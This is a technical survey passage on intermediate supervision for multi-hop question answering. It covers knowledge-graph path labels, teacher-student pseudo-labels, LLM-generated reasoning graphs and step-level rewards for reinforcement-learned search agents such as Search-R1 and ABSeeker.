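Path labels don't have to take longer to collect than answers. Yih and colleagues had one expert label 50 questions in two ways. Finding the answers on the Freebase website took 82 seconds per question, and 92% of the results were correct. Building a query took 21 seconds and gave correct answers 94% of the time. The interface helped considerably by suggesting entities and relations, and most of the questions were simple. Queries also saved the expert from collecting long lists of answers one by one. The accuracy figures may be too high, given the errors that the 2025 audit found in WebQuestionsSP.

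When a question requires many documents, annotators can produce the intermediate labels in the course of finding the answer. *MoNaCo* (2025) includes questions that may need dozens of documents, such as whether people in Midwestern US states support same-sex marriage more than people in the Deep South. It is impractical for one annotator to answer these directly, so skilled workers split each question into steps and other workers answer the steps.

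*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) takes its labels from the paths used to build the questions. Giving search agents partial credit based on these paths raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on multi-hop datasets from 34.2 to 41.5. A language model can also supply the labels. Hu and Ji's retriever found the right passages for 88% of HotpotQA questions when trained on labels that a language model made from the answers, and for 90% when trained on annotators' labels.

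People often disagree about evidence. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017) reports a test in which crowd workers judged samples from WikiHop. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.25 on whether the texts supported the answer and 0.28 on whether the answer needed more than one document.

More careful procedures produce much higher agreement between annotators. Chu and colleagues' annotators scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a similar scale for yes-or-no judgements about reasoning traces, and 0.75 when judging why a step was unsupported. Checking every step still gives annotators more chances to disagree than checking one answer. For *StepGap* (2026), two annotators with graduate training labeled 181 steps after a practice session. They needed an explicit rule to distinguish evidence about the wrong entity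 from evidence about the right entity that doesn't establish the claim.

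## Intermediate labels inferred from the answer

When nobody has labelled the steps of a question, an algorithm can try to infer them from the known answer. For the question about *The Nine Lives of Fritz the Cat*, the film and the genre are the two ends of the path, and the algorithm can search the graph for people and films that connect them. Training then uses the result as a pseudo-label, much like a label from an annotator. The search happens only in training because it needs the answer, which isn't available for new questions.

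Knowing both ends of the path rules out most of the graph but often leaves several candidates, since directors as well as actors can connect the film to the genre. Choosing among them requires a further assumption about what the right path looks like, and the pseudo-labels are wrong wherever that assumption fails.

### The shortest path

Sun, Bedrax-Weiss and Cohen (2019), in *PullNet*, assume that the right path is a shortest one. Their system starts from the entities named in the question and builds a small graph around them. In each round, a classifier picks entities to expand, and the system retrieves facts about them. When the graph is complete, a similar classifier picks the answer. Training the first classifier takes three steps:

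1. Find all the shortest paths in the knowledge graph from the question's entities to its answers.
2. Mark every entity on any of these paths, and record its distance from the start.
3. In each round, teach the classifier to expand the entities that lead to marked entities one step further out.

If the classifier misses a marked entity, training adds it to the graph anyway, so that later rounds can continue from it.

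PullNet reached 91.4% Hits@1 on MetaQA's three-hop questions, compared with 77.7% for GRAFT-Net, an earlier system that collects its whole graph at once. On the development questions of ComplexWebQuestions, PullNet scored 47.2% and GRAFT-Net 32.8%. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because PullNet also retrieves in rounds, and the paper includes no version that retrieves in rounds without the labels.

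A shortest path can be spurious. If the answer is also the genre of *The Nine Lives of Fritz the Cat*, the shortest path is the single link "has_genre", and the actors get no label. If the film has a different genre, a path through a director may be as short as the path through the actors, and PullNet then marks both. The shortest path is also wrong in the earlier example of siblings who share a nationality.

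Short paths are still worth preferring, because the number of possible walks grows quickly with length, and so does the number that reach the answer by coincidence. Lan and colleagues describe another system that therefore trains its intermediate predictions on the final answer, which pushes it towards the shortest path. This helps avoid spurious paths that are longer than the right one, but makes shorter ones more likely.

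PullNet can tolerate some bad labels because they affect only what it retrieves. If it retrieves an unnecessary director, the final classifier can ignore that person. Missing an actor is worse, because the system may then never retrieve the films it needs.

The labels also depend on a complete graph. In one set of tests, Sun and colleagues removed half of the facts but still computed the training labels from the full graph, which would be impossible if those facts were really missing. They acknowledge that this gives the model more information than question-answer pairs alone.

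### Paths that resemble the question

The wording of the question is another clue. *Stepwise Reasoning for Multi-Relation Question Answering over Knowledge Graph with Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains an agent called SRN that extends its path one step at a time. According to the survey by Lan and colleagues, SRN earns intermediate rewards based on how similar in meaning the question is to the relations it has followed. "Starred_actors" should match a question about actors better than "directed_by" does, so this reward can distinguish between two paths that always reach the same answer. It is less useful for the question about the songs Justin Bieber writes, because the relations for recordings and for compositions both concern songs.

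A master's thesis by Feng (2021), in *Natural Language Question Answering via Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, builds on SRN and tests potential-based reward shaping. In this technique, a function Φ scores each state, and a step from state s to state s′ earns

Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

if we leave out the discount for later rewards. As with rewards for changes in the chance of success, a path's total depends only on where it starts and ends, so shaping favours the right path over a spurious one only if Φ is higher at the end of the right path.

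Shaping raised Hits@1 on both of Feng's datasets, MetaQA and PathQuestion. The gain could come from more frequent feedback as well as better paths. SRN scored 75.2% on MetaQA's three-hop questions, well below PullNet, though the two systems differ in much more than their intermediate signals.

### Saving a path that worked

A system can also use its own successful programs as labels. Lan and colleagues describe a system that searches for programs, stores the best program found for each question, and then trains on it as a "pseudo-gold" program. They present this as a way to stabilize training and keep spurious programs from misdirecting it. But the system can still store a spurious program if that program earns the full reward.

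In the earlier example, the right path has probability 0.1, a spurious path has 0.3, and the rest fail. If the system saves the first successful path it samples as a pseudo-label, it will save the spurious one three times out of four. Training on that spurious label gives a gradient of 0.7 on the spurious path's score and −0.1 on the right path's. With the outcome reward, the gradient on the right path's score was positive, at 0.06, so a wrong pseudo-label can do more harm than no label.

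Keeping several paths can reduce this risk. Wang, Srinivasan and Jin (2022), in *A New Concept of Knowledge based Question Answering (KBQA) System*, point out that training on one labelled path ignores other correct paths, and propose learning from several paths using only the answer as a label. This avoids committing to an early mistake, but some of the extra paths may also be spurious.

### Searching from both ends

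He et al. train a student model to answer questions and a teacher model to produce intermediate labels for the student. The teacher infers these labels by reasoning forwards from the question and backwards from the answer.

The student, which they call NSM, keeps a probability distribution over the entities in the graph. Let p⁽ᵏ⁾ be the distribution after step k. At the start, all the probability is on the topic entity. Each step then works as follows:

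1. The model gives more weight to some words of the question than others and combines them into an instruction, a list of numbers. For the film question, the first instruction should concentrate on "actors in".
2. It compares the instruction with the relation on every link, and multiplies the result by the probability of the entity where the link starts.
3. It adds up these results for each entity that the links lead to, combines them with what it has already stored about that entity, and converts the scores into the new distribution p⁽ᵏ⁾.

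An entity therefore tends to get a high probability if it has a suitable link from an entity that was probable one step earlier.

The teacher has the same basic design but reasons in both directions. For a three-hop question, forward reasoning should reach the right people after one step and the right films after two. Backward reasoning should reach the films after one step and the people after two. In general, the forward distribution after k of n steps should match the backward distribution after n − k steps. The teacher's consistency loss measures how far they disagree:

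L_c = Σ JS(p_f⁽ᵏ⁾, p_b⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾), taken over k from 1 to n − 1.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The teacher's full loss is

L_teacher = L_f + λ_b L_b + λ_c L_c,

where L_f penalizes forward reasoning for missing the answers and L_b penalizes backward reasoning for missing the topic entities. He et al. found that 0.1 and 0.01 were good weights for λ_b and λ_c.

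In the parallel version of the teacher, forward and backward reasoning are separate networks connected only by the consistency loss. In the hybrid version, backward reasoning starts from the final state of forward reasoning and uses the same instructions in reverse order.

Once the teacher has finished training, the pseudo-label for step k is the average of its two distributions:

p_t⁽ᵏ⁾ = ½ (p_f⁽ᵏ⁾ + p_b⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾).

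The student then learns from the answer and from these labels together:

L_student = KL(p_s⁽ⁿ⁾, p*) + λ Σ KL(p_s⁽ᵏ⁾, p_t⁽ᵏ⁾), with k again running from 1 to n − 1.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, and p* divides the probability equally among the correct answers.

### *The Music Lovers* again

In the earlier question about the genres of films by the screenwriter of *The Music Lovers*, the untaught student split its probability almost evenly between the screenwriter (Melvyn Bragg) and the director, and it gave the wrong genre. The correct path goes from Bragg to *Play Dirty*, another film he wrote, and then to its genre, "War".

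The teacher gave Bragg a probability of 0.99. After training on the teacher's labels, the student answered "War" with the same probability. This demonstrates the method well, but without those labels, the student's path led to a wrong answer, so the example doesn't show that the teacher can correct a spurious path that leads to the right answer.

Bragg also wrote *Isadora*, so it is another valid film at the second hop. The graph doesn't include its genre, so backward reasoning from "War" can't reach it. The consistency loss then discourages the teacher from selecting *Isadora*, even though it is correct.

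Agreement between forward and backward reasoning can't exclude every spurious path. Suppose all the directors' films have the right genre. Forward reasoning can go from the original film to its directors, then to their films, then to the genre, and backward reasoning can retrace the same path. The two agree completely, so all three parts of the teacher's loss are zero.

He and colleagues rely on the director's other films to explain how their method handles the film question. Forward reasoning through the director, Robert Taylor, also reaches *Devil's Doorway* and *Coffin Rock*, which backward reasoning from the answer doesn't reach in one step. The teacher has to avoid Taylor to keep the two directions consistent. Like Path Spuriousness, this works only if the spurious path also leads to a wrong answer.

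### What the teacher improved

He et al. compared the intermediate entities of the teacher and the untaught student on MetaQA's three-hop questions. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Hop 1 precision | Hop 1 recall | Hop 1 F1 | Hop 2 precision | Hop 2 recall | Hop 2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 61.0 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 99.9 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Parallel teacher | 80.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 95.0 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
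| Hybrid teacher | 99.9 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 99.7 | 63.0 | 75.4 |

At the first hop, the hybrid teacher selected almost no wrong entities but missed slightly more of the right ones than the student did. At the second hop, both teachers had a lower F1 than the student. Missing facts, as with *Isadora*, may explain some of the lost recall.

Surprisingly, nearly all of the student's second-hop entities were right, even though many of its first-hop entities were wrong. If it had regularly followed directors to their films, many of those films should have been wrong too. It may have recovered because the second step follows links to films in which a person starred, and a director who never acted has no such links. The low first-hop precision of 61.0% therefore probably overstates how often the student followed a spurious path all the way to its answers, 98.9% of which were correct.

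The next table shows how different teachers affected the student's Hits@1 on two harder datasets.

| Teacher | WebQuestionsSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 47.6 |
| Forward only | 70.7 | 47.2 |
| Backward only | 71.1 | 47.1 |
| Hybrid without consistency loss | 73.0 | 47.5 |
| Parallel | 73.9 | 48.3 |
| Hybrid | 74.3 | 48.8 |

With the hybrid teacher, the student answered about 92 more of the 1,639 WebQuestionsSP test questions correctly, and about 42 more of the 3,531 in ComplexWebQuestions. The second gain is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

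A forward-only teacher reasons the same way as the student, but it still raised the WebQuestionsSP score by two points. Some of the improvement there may come from training on another model's probabilities, which often helps even without new information. On ComplexWebQuestions, the forward-only teacher did slightly worse than no teacher, and only the versions with the consistency loss did clearly better.

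On MetaQA's three-hop questions, the student scored 98.9% with or without a teacher. He and colleagues suspected that the student already had more than enough data, since each part of MetaQA has around 100,000 training questions built from at most 300 templates. When they kept only one question per template, the student scored 90.6% without a teacher, 95.6% with the hybrid teacher, and 97.0% with the parallel teacher.

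The labels therefore helped most when there were few answers to learn from. This is consistent with the labels giving the student more feedback, but it is weaker evidence that they rule out spurious paths. With one question per template, even the score on one-hop questions, which have no intermediate entity to find, rose from 93.3% to 94.3%.

The paper does not report precision or recall for the taught student's intermediate entities. Apart from the *Music Lovers* example, it shows only that the teacher's first-hop labels are more precise and that the student's answers improve on some datasets, so it is unclear whether the student learned to follow better paths. The experiment that measures the labels also uses MetaQA, where the labels made no difference to three-hop answers with full training data.

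### Sentences that change the model's confidence

Ordinary text has no links for a backward search to follow, so Lee and colleagues use a model's confidence instead. For a HotpotQA question Q with answer A, they take the two needed paragraphs, D, and start from the sentence that contains the answer. They then add one sentence at a time, choosing the sentence S with the highest value of

P(A | Q, E + S) − P(A | Q, D − E − S),

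where E is the set of sentences chosen so far. The first term is the model's confidence in the answer when it reads only the chosen sentences. The second is its confidence when it reads everything else. A good set of evidence should make the first high and the second low. They stop when adding a sentence no longer helps, or after five rounds.

The chosen sentences serve as examples of complete evidence, from which the model should answer confidently. Lee and colleagues also make three kinds of incomplete evidence:

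- the sentence with the answer and nothing else
- that sentence with irrelevant paragraphs
- one needed paragraph with one irrelevant paragraph

The model shouldn't be confident when the evidence is incomplete. But training it to spread its probability evenly in these cases can also make it less confident when the evidence is complete. A second output layer therefore learns to answer from incomplete evidence, and so to take shortcuts. The main output layer is trained to give different predictions from the second one on the incomplete texts.

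The table shows answer F1. The baseline model was trained on one paragraph at a time, and the challenge set is the 1,653 development questions on which it scored zero when tested the same way.

| Model | Text at test time | All questions | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one paragraph | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| Baseline | two paragraphs | 62.0 | 30.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | one paragraph | 32.6 | 19.8 |
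| Lee and colleagues | two paragraphs | 68.1 | 41.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | selected sentences | 70.2 | 44.6 |

The drop from 68.7 to 32.6 with one paragraph is the clearest sign that the new model has learned to hold back from answering when a paragraph is missing. It doesn't prove that the model connects the paragraphs when it has both.

The challenge set is a less convincing test. It contains only questions the baseline got wrong, which gives any different model an advantage. The new model also scored 19.8 on it using single paragraphs, so some of these questions can still be answered by a shortcut or a lucky guess.

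When Lee and colleagues trained without the complete-evidence examples, F1 fell to 68.5 on all questions and 40.8 on the challenge set. Also removing the incomplete-evidence examples lowered F1 on all questions to 66.4 but left the challenge-set score unchanged. The full system beat the two-paragraph baseline by 14 points on the challenge set, so the pseudo-labels account for only about four of those points. The rest must come from other differences, such as training on pairs of paragraphs. Combining the method with a much stronger retrieval system raised F1 by 0.7 on all questions and 1.6 on the challenge set.

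### Shortcuts that get into the labels

When the method used the full model's confidence, its labels included 87% of the annotated evidence sentences, with a precision of 61%. When it used the baseline's confidence, they included 64%, with a precision of 58%.

The bonobo question shows why a model that takes shortcuts makes a poor labeller. If the model answers by picking the only animal in the text, deleting the sentence about the nature reserve won't change its confidence. The method then leaves that sentence out of the label, so the label lacks the same hop as the model's reasoning.

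The gap between the full model and the baseline is probably wider than 87% against 64%, because the method starts with the answer sentence and doesn't have to find it. HotpotQA's training questions have 2.38 evidence sentences on average. If the answer sentence is always one of them, a rough estimate is that the full model found three quarters of the others and the baseline found just over a third. Those other sentences are the ones that show whether a model used the first hop.

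Lee et al. describe their method as needing no evidence annotations, but it uses HotpotQA's labels for the two paragraphs needed to answer each question. These labels narrow the search from ten paragraphs to two and supply the incomplete examples. With only questions and answers, the method would first have to find the right paragraphs, and a model that takes shortcuts might also choose the wrong ones.

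### Labels written by language models

A language model may be a better labeller because it has knowledge from outside the dataset. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested how well nine models can write out the steps of all 2,417 development questions in MuSiQue. Each model received the question and its paragraphs, including distractors, and had to write the sub-questions with their answers and evidence and state which steps depend on which. One question asks which currency is used where Billy Giles died. The currency step depends on the step that finds Northern Ireland, which depends on the step that finds Belfast.

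The table gives results for five of the models, in percent. A dependency counts as recovered if both of its steps match the reference and the model's graph connects them in the right direction. For the last column, every part of the graph has to match.

| Model | Steps recovered | Dependencies recovered | Whole graph matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0 | 89.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 | 93.4 | 80.9 | 36.1 |
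| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.1 | 69.2 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 61.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 34.4 | 5.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered nearly all the steps. The share of dependencies it recovered fell moderately on longer questions, from 92.0% with two hops to 81.4% with four, while Llama 3.1 70B's share fell from 78.0% to 34.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so newer models can probably do better.

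Complete labels are harder to get right than single steps, and fewer than half of Claude's graphs matched the reference in full. Another 9% differed only by harmless extra steps. The most common real error was citing the wrong paragraphs. Sub-answers were also weak. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct sub-questions, Claude's answers had an F1 of 69.7 and GPT-5's had 46.8. Some of those losses may come from wording, since a longer answer gets a lower F1 even when it is right.

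The step scores depend on the similarity threshold for matching sub-questions. Two sub-questions count as the same if their similarity score is at least 0.85. Raising that threshold to 0.95 cuts the average recovery rate across the nine models from 83.6% to 50.4%, although the ranking of the models hardly changes. MuSiQue also has only one reference graph per question, so a valid alternative can count as a mistake.

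Some of the models' mistakes look like skipped hops. In an easier test, the models received all the correct steps and only had to connect them. Llama 3.1 70B replaced a needed dependency with a shortcut in 19.2% of its graphs, compared with 1.3% for Claude. In the Billy Giles question, such a shortcut might connect Belfast directly to the currency, and a student trained on that label would learn to skip Northern Ireland too.

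Small changes to the prompt also mattered for weaker models. Changing only the example of the output format raised the share of Qwen3-8B's graphs with exactly the right connections from 44% to 79%. Qwen3-8B had often copied the original example's pattern and left the final question unconnected.

The models in this study weren't given the reference answers. A developer who has them could discard every graph that ends at the wrong answer, which would remove many mistakes. But like an outcome reward, this filter would keep spurious graphs that end at the right answer.

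Liu and colleagues also didn't train any model on the generated graphs, so their results measure the labels themselves, not the labels' effect on a student model. Hu and Ji's retriever did nearly as well with a language model's labels as with annotators' labels, which is somewhat encouraging. However, those labels only identify passages, so they specify much less of the reasoning than a full graph does.

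Wrong dependencies can lead to worse answers when a system relies on them. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues compared the reference graphs with 446 usable graphs in which Llama 3.1 70B had made mistakes in the connections. When the graph was only part of the prompt, the mistakes barely changed answer F1, from 62.2 to 62.0. When the system answered each step using the results of connected steps, F1 fell from 65.7 to 59.9.

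## Rewards for intermediate steps in search agents

Search-R1, which often wrote nothing about the passages it had retrieved, learned to search from final answers alone. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, train a language model with a simple loop:

1. The model writes some reasoning.
2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query between two markers.
3. A program pauses the model, runs the query and adds the retrieved passages to the text.
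4. The model reads them, reasons further, and either searches again or answers.

The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit. The only reward is the answer's exact match score. Training ignores the words in the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. Across seven question-answering datasets, this method scored 41% higher than methods that add retrieved passages to a prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 20% higher with a 3-billion-parameter one. *ReSearch* (2025) uses much the same method, also without examples of reasoning steps.

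### How GRPO divides the credit

Search-R1 can learn with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes every word the model wrote in attempt i more likely if the advantage A_i is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent makes five attempts at a question and only one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so every word in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.79 and every word in the others gets −0.45.

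If all five attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the answers, even if one attempt found half of the evidence and the others found none. Such ties are common. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, found ties in 332 of 768 sets of five attempts from short training runs. In 183 of those 332 sets, every answer scored zero.

GRPO's other weakness, which it shares with REINFORCE, is that it gives every step in an attempt the same credit. A bad search in the successful attempt gets 1.79, and a good search in a failed attempt gets −0.45.

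In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimate that 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalized in a 7-billion-parameter model were probably good. They counted a step as good if successful attempts at the same question had also retrieved every document that the step retrieved. Human reviewers judged 89 of 100 such steps helpful.

In *ABSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the steps of much longer web searches. Nearly 10% of steps in failed attempts made useful progress, and about 4% of steps in successful attempts were poor. But like the step labels of Uesato and colleagues, these scores don't penalize true but irrelevant steps, so the 4% isn't an estimate of spurious reasoning.

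### Three ways to score a search

Huang et al. provide the most controlled comparison of rewards for intermediate steps. They built 14,000 training questions, most with two to four hops, by joining facts from Wikidata that also appear in Wikipedia. Each question comes with its sub-questions, their answers, the passages that support them, and a record of which sub-questions depend on which. The researchers used these labels to compare three measures of an agent's progress:

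- **Evidence coverage** is the share of sub-questions for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages.
- **Coverage with dependencies** counts a sub-question only if the ones it depends on also count.
- **Answer match** is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer, and 0 until then.

In one example, an agent had to find which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The question has three sub-questions: who the monarch was (Naratheinkha), who his father was (Narathu), and what dynasty Narathu belonged to (Pagan). The agent's first search returned a passage identifying Naratheinkha as the monarch and another describing Narathu as a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not the passage stating that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

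Coverage is therefore 2/3. Coverage with dependencies is 1/3, because the dynasty doesn't count until the agent has evidence for the father. Answer match would already be 1, since one passage names the Pagan dynasty.

An agent could stop here and correctly answer "Pagan" without establishing the link between the two kings. This would be disconnected reasoning. Only coverage with dependencies withholds credit for the unconnected fact. If a later search finds the missing passage, the agent gets credit for the father and the dynasty together.

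With all three measures, the reward for a search is the amount by which it raises the agent's previous best score, so retrieving the same passage again brings no reward.

### Credit for the attempt or for the search

Huang and colleagues tried two ways of using these scores. The first adds a quarter of the attempt's total progress to its answer reward, and GRPO then spreads the resulting advantage over the whole attempt as usual. The second, local credit, leaves the answer's advantage unchanged. It compares each search with the searches at the same point in the other attempts, and adds credit only to the words of the query:

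advantage of a query's words = A_i + 0.5 × (standardized progress of that search),

leaving out a factor for the query's length.

Suppose all five attempts at the Burmese question end in wrong answers, and only one makes any progress, when its first search raises coverage to 0.67. Without step rewards, every advantage is zero. If the progress counts towards the whole attempt, that attempt's reward becomes 0.17 and the others stay at zero. GRPO standardizes this small difference into an advantage of 1.79, which also reinforces the wrong answer. Local credit instead adds about 0.89 to the words of the successful query and nothing to the wrong answer.

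They trained Qwen3-4B with each method, using F1 as the answer reward. The table shows answer F1 on seven datasets, four of them multi-hop.

| Training | Multi-hop | Single-hop | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 46.26 | 56.65 | 51.25 |
| Coverage, whole attempt | 48.40 | 57.22 | 52.64 |
| Coverage with dependencies, whole attempt | 48.05 | 57.99 | 52.82 |
| Answer match, whole attempt | 48.38 | 57.28 | 52.66 |
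| Coverage, local | 51.07 | 57.88 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies, local | 49.37 | 56.84 | 52.96 |
| Answer match, local | 49.33 | 58.03 | 53.51 |

Every step reward improved on the answer reward alone. Local coverage credit helped most, raising F1 by 3.09 points overall and by 4.81 on multi-hop questions. Huang et al. shuffled the credit among attempts at the same question to check whether it had to go to the right search. Shuffling lowered F1 from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match.

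They also applied local coverage credit only to questions whose attempts had tied answer scores, which gave an F1 of 52.07. Applying it only to questions whose attempts had different scores gave 54.02, which kept nearly the full gain. Breaking ties therefore contributed less than dividing the credit better within attempts. One reason may be that step rewards often tie too. Coverage with dependencies differed between attempts in only 35 of the 183 sets where every answer scored zero.

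Requiring the dependencies lowered F1 by 1.4 points under local credit, even though the coverage measure that requires them best fits the idea of a multi-hop question. Huang and colleagues suggest that it matters which search gets the credit, since the dependencies can delay credit until a later search. But the two coverage measures differed in only 310 of 7,680 training attempts (4%), which seems too few to explain the drop. Some of it may be chance, because they report only one result for each method.

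In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model three times with each of three rewards. Average exact match varied by 3 to 5 points by chance between runs with the same reward. A 4-billion-parameter model may vary less. In Huang et al.'s comparison, local coverage credit improved scores on all seven datasets, but a single run that went well by chance could also produce that result.

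### More evidence, but no better use of it

Huang and colleagues tested the answer-trained agent and the one with local coverage credit on 1,200 more questions with labelled evidence.

| | Answer reward only | With local coverage credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 27.5% | 32.0% |
| Questions with all the evidence | 142 | 167 |
| Questions with none of the evidence | 616 | 551 |
| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

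The second agent found more evidence with almost the same number of searches. But when the two agents found the same share of the evidence, their F1 scores were similar. Huang et al. conclude that the reward mainly helped the agent find evidence rather than use it. The comparison is rough, because the questions at each level of coverage differ between the agents. The result also fits the method, which gives local credit only to the words of the queries, whereas VERITAS rewards reasoning about the retrieved passages.

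The experiment shows that retrieval improved, but it doesn't show that spurious reasoning decreased, because a right answer with low coverage isn't necessarily spurious. For example, one question asks where an American historian of visual media has been a professor since 1966. The answer-trained agent found a passage that identified Robert A. Rosenstone and named Caltech, and it answered correctly with a coverage of 0.5. The other agent gave the same answer after retrieving a second labelled passage, which raised its coverage to 1. The first agent's answer was just as well founded, because the one passage it found was enough to answer the question.

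Full coverage doesn't prove good reasoning either, since an agent with all three Burmese passages could still pick "Pagan" just because it's the only dynasty in the text. Huang and colleagues didn't test for this. They could have, for example, removed the passage about Naratheinkha's father and asked the question again.

### Rewarding the documents an agent finds

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S³-R1*, use MuSiQue's labels for the documents needed to answer each question. Their reward is

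R = (exact match + recall) / 2,

where recall is the share of the needed documents that the agent retrieved during the attempt. A right answer after finding one of two documents earns 0.75, and the same answer after finding both earns 1. This reward can therefore favour a complete search over a shortcut even when both give the right answer. But a right answer with no documents earns 0.5, the same as a wrong answer with all of them.

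The table shows average results for single attempts, in percent, before the researchers added synthetic training questions.

| Dataset | Exact match, Search-R1 | Exact match, new training | Recall, Search-R1 | Recall, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 25.4 | 31.7 | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.8 | 47.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| HotpotQA | 29.8 | 44.1 | 56.3 | 72.1 |

These gains can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Goel et al. also changed the limits on how far each update can move the model. Their Search-R1 runs tended to collapse, while the new training stayed stable for much longer, so the new limits may account for much of the improvement.

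### Estimating which facts are useful

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) presents FactAgent, which needs no labels for documents. After a search, the agent can record facts as triples. The training algorithm groups triples with the same meaning across six attempts at a question, then estimates how useful each fact is:

V = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − (share of all attempts that succeeded).

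N is the number of attempts that recorded the fact, and S is the number of those that succeeded. The added constants keep a fact that appears only once or twice from getting an extreme value. The algorithm rewards the agent for recording facts with high values and passes a fifth of that reward back to the search that found them.

This method can favour a spurious path for the same reason as the outcome reward. Suppose three of the six attempts at the film question reach the right genre through the directors, one reaches it through the actors, and two fail. The success rate is 0.67. A fact about the directors that appears in all three of those attempts gets a credit of 3.5/4 − 0.67 = 0.21, while a fact about the actors gets 1.5/2 − 0.67 = 0.08. Both facts always led to the right answer, but the director fact, which is spurious, gets more credit because more attempts used it.

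With a 7-billion-parameter model, the step rewards raised exact match from 40.5% to 51.2% on average and from 31.4% to 45.8% on multi-hop questions. Part of this gain probably comes from FactAgent's design. At each step, the agent sees only the latest search result and the facts it has recorded, so any fact it doesn't record is lost at the next search. An outcome reward gives little guidance on what to record, and without step rewards FactAgent scored below the 43.2% the paper lists for Search-R1.

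The study also evaluated the agent's intermediate steps by measuring the share of facts in HotpotQA's supporting text that the agent recorded. This share rose by nearly 40% from its initial level during training with step rewards, but showed no clear upward trend with the outcome reward alone.

### Working back from the answer to the clues

ABSeeker deals with harder web searches, where a question combines many conditions and may take more than 100 steps to answer. Before training, a language model receives each question with its answer and searches the web for the clues that connect them. For a question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, the clues include the brand's use of ceramides, its purchase by L'Oréal, and the 1904 graduation of L'Oréal's founder.

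The language model then scores every step the agent takes. Each step starts at 1, with these adjustments:

- finding or confirming a correct clue: +0.8
- ruling out a wrong candidate: +0.4
- rejecting a correct clue: −0.8
- submitting the right answer: +1
- submitting a wrong answer: −1

Scores range from 0 to 2. In one failed attempt, the step that connected ceramides to CeraVe scored 1.8, a later return to a wrong candidate scored 0.2, and the wrong final answer scored 0.

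Training standardizes these scores and also gives each step some credit for the scores of later steps. That credit is divided by four for each step back, so the final answer's score counts for only 1/64 of its value three steps earlier and has almost no direct effect on the first searches.

Lu and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO, starting both from the same partly trained 4-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, accuracy was 37.3% with step scores and 33.5% without them. On the text questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, accuracy was 81.6% with step scores and 77.7% without them. The starting model had already learned from the same kind of step scores, so the comparison shows what they add during reinforcement learning.

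A clue can cover a condition that a shortcut would skip. For example, an agent that guesses CeraVe without checking the founder's graduation gets no bonus for that clue, but it still gets the full bonus for the right answer. An irrelevant step keeps the neutral score of 1, so the method encourages checking the conditions but doesn't directly penalize a spurious path. The benchmarks score only answers, and the agent trained on step scores also searched for longer, so its higher accuracy may come from more thorough searching.

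| Study | Source of the step reward | Answer score without and with it | Measure of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | labelled passages | F1: 51.3, 54.3 | evidence retrieved |
| Goel and colleagues | labelled documents | exact match on MuSiQue: 25.4, 31.7 (update limits also changed) | documents retrieved |
| *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* | facts common in successful attempts | exact match: 40.5, 51.2 | facts recorded |
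| Lu and colleagues | clues recovered from the answer | accuracy on BrowseComp: 33.5, 37.3 | none on the benchmarks |

All the path measures in the table concern what an agent finds or records. None tests whether its right answers depended on that information.

### Rewards that leave right answers alone

Some step rewards apply only to failed attempts, so they can't penalize a spurious path that reaches the right answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, gave a bonus of 0.1 when the answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the right one. The reward for right answers did not change.

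This bonus didn't reliably help. With GRPO, average exact match went from 38.2% to 38.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 41.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. With PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, exact match fell for both models. Jin et al. conclude that agents already learn to write good queries from the outcome reward. Huang and colleagues had better results with answer match, but they also gave credit in successful attempts and used a different model.

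CalibAdv, a method by Wu, Xie and colleagues, reduces the penalty on a step in a failed attempt according to the share of the documents it retrieved that successful attempts also retrieved. If successful attempts looked up the directors, the method penalizes failed attempts less for searching for them.

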